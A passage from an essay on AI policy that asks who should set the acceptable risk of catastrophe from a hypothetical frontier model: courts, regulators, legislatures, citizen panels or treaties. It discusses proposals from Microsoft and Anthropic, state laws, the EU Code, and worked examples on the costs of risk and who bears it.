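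Courts have no stake in M's profits, and they hear from the people it injures. Kierans and colleagues argue that even a voluntary framework, such as the one published by NIST, the American standards agency, already has potential legal force, because judges ask what a reasonable developer would have done. The frameworks that California and New York require companies to publish could become evidence in the same way. But courts act only after an injury, and M's catastrophe would already have killed 100,000 people. Kierans and colleagues would therefore add certification by a federal body, modeled on nuclear power, where a cap on liability can reward companies for adopting strict safety practices.

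### Should a regulator decide?

Some of the companies now want governments to do more. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing before the release of models that advance the frontier. Microsoft argues that nobody yet understands such models well and that governments hold sensitive data that testers need. Microsoft also wants legislation that would let governments intervene in stages, first by asking for more information or safeguards and eventually by restricting a developer's access to computing power. Governments would keep authority over "consequential decisions".

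This would be a large change from the current 30-day review, which is voluntary for American developers. But Microsoft's summary proposes no figure for how much risk is acceptable. If government testers confirmed that M had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, they would still need someone to tell them whether that was low enough to pass.

Lotz reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants federal law to include risk assessments, audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself without human guidance, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. Someone would have to enforce the speed limits, so such a law would in practice give the government some power to make developers slow down or pause. Anthropic is trying a very mild version on itself. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before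 using the model for research on more capable ones. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to, whereas both congressional drafts would override state laws.

One objection to giving regulators this power is that they lack the expertise. The experts who led the drafting of Europe's safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but said there were far too few of them. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, and found that following frontier developments was "nobody's job". They recommended copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff unusually well, hires quickly and has recruited from the leading companies. People also move from policy work to the companies. By the time Carnegie published its report, one of the report's writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, though another writer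 had gone to the California office that receives incident reports.

The lack of expertise is a serious obstacle to checking a model but a smaller one to choosing a limit. British ministers needed engineers to estimate the risk from Canvey Island's chemical plants, but they judged it just tolerable without being engineers themselves.

A second objection is that rules age quickly. The Code's drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. The American threshold is ten times as high and covers too few models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that it missed the latest models from China's DeepSeek, although American government tests had found them much easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Department of Technology must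 recommend updates every year from 2027. Even Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which favours a limited law, says the law's value depends on keeping the definition of "frontier" up to date.

These are faults in rules based on computing power, which is only a rough sign of danger. A limit on harm would last longer, because a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths will mean the same thing in ten years. The tests that show whether a model meets the limit would still need replacing regularly.

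Regulation can also protect companies that are already large. If the required tests cost $5 million a model, testing one model would take 1 per cent of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $500 million, and a quarter of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. This is a reason to be a little suspicious when Microsoft and Anthropic ask for mandatory testing, though their interest doesn't make them wrong. The Code's easier treatment of similar models also favours established developers, because they can compare a new model with their own earlier ones. A newcomer has no earlier models and rarely knows enough about anyone else's to make the comparison.

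California and New York avoid much of this problem by placing the heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. However, this exempts a small company even if its model is very dangerous. Public funding for the tests might be better, since it would spare small companies the cost without exempting their models.

### Should the public decide?

How much risk some people should bear for the benefit of others is a political question, and legislatures usually settle such questions. So far they have avoided this one. New York's legislature came closest when it adopted a standard of "unreasonable" risk, which it later removed.

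A panel of ordinary citizens might help set the limit on risk. Its members could spend weeks studying the evidence, which people answering a survey can't do, and then recommend a limit for the legislature to vote on. The European Code gives the public a role only at an earlier stage, when a developer is gathering information about a risk. It lists surveys and community consultations among the ways to gather that information, and leaves the developer to decide what to do with the answers.

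These bodies could share the decision. A legislature could set the ceiling, a regulator could test whether M was below it, the developer could bear the burden of proof, and courts could award compensation to people who were injured anyway. Britain regulates nuclear power roughly this way, although the regulator sets most of the figures itself. For AI, the weak point would be the testing, because if nobody could check whether M was below the ceiling, the decision would rest on the developer's own estimate.

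### Those who bear the risk without the benefit

Even a careful legislature mainly answers to its own voters. Suppose M is on sale in countries with an eighth of the world's people, and a catastrophe would kill people everywhere in proportion to population. Without a filter, M prevents 100 deaths a year in medicine, all in the countries that have it. It also causes 100 expected deaths a year from catastrophe, 12.5 in those countries and 87.5 elsewhere. Legislators who counted only their own people would see a net gain of 87.5 lives a year, even though the net gain for the world is zero.

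They would still require the available filter, because it would prevent about 11 deaths a year among their own people for $20 million. The better filter would prevent 9 more deaths a year worldwide, only about 1.1 of them at home. At $13 million a life, that improvement would be worth $117 million a year if they counted everyone, but less than $15 million if they counted only their own people.

Each of the four standards has difficulty accounting for people who face M's dangers without using it. A standard based on users' expectations leaves them out, and so does a comparison with human advisers. The alternative-design standard counts their lives in full, but it also allows a developer to stop adding safeguards when the burden on customers becomes too great. The safety of people who get nothing from M therefore depends on what its customers are willing to give up.

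A ceiling protects them best, but a single ceiling may not be fair to everyone. HSE let workers, who are paid for their jobs, run ten times the risk it allowed for the public. By the same reasoning, people who get no medical advice from M could ask for a stricter limit than its patients. But M can't have a separate limit for each group, because one catastrophe would threaten them all. The regulator would have to either apply the strictest limit to everybody, in which case some patients would die waiting for M to meet it, or apply a looser limit to people who had never agreed to it.

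International agreements could help governments reach the same view of how dangerous M is. Microsoft proposes that governments make their tests compatible, accept one another's results and prepare together for serious incidents. But a country where M isn't on sale has no release to approve or block, so its people would need a treaty, or the goodwill of another country's legislature, to have any influence on the limit.
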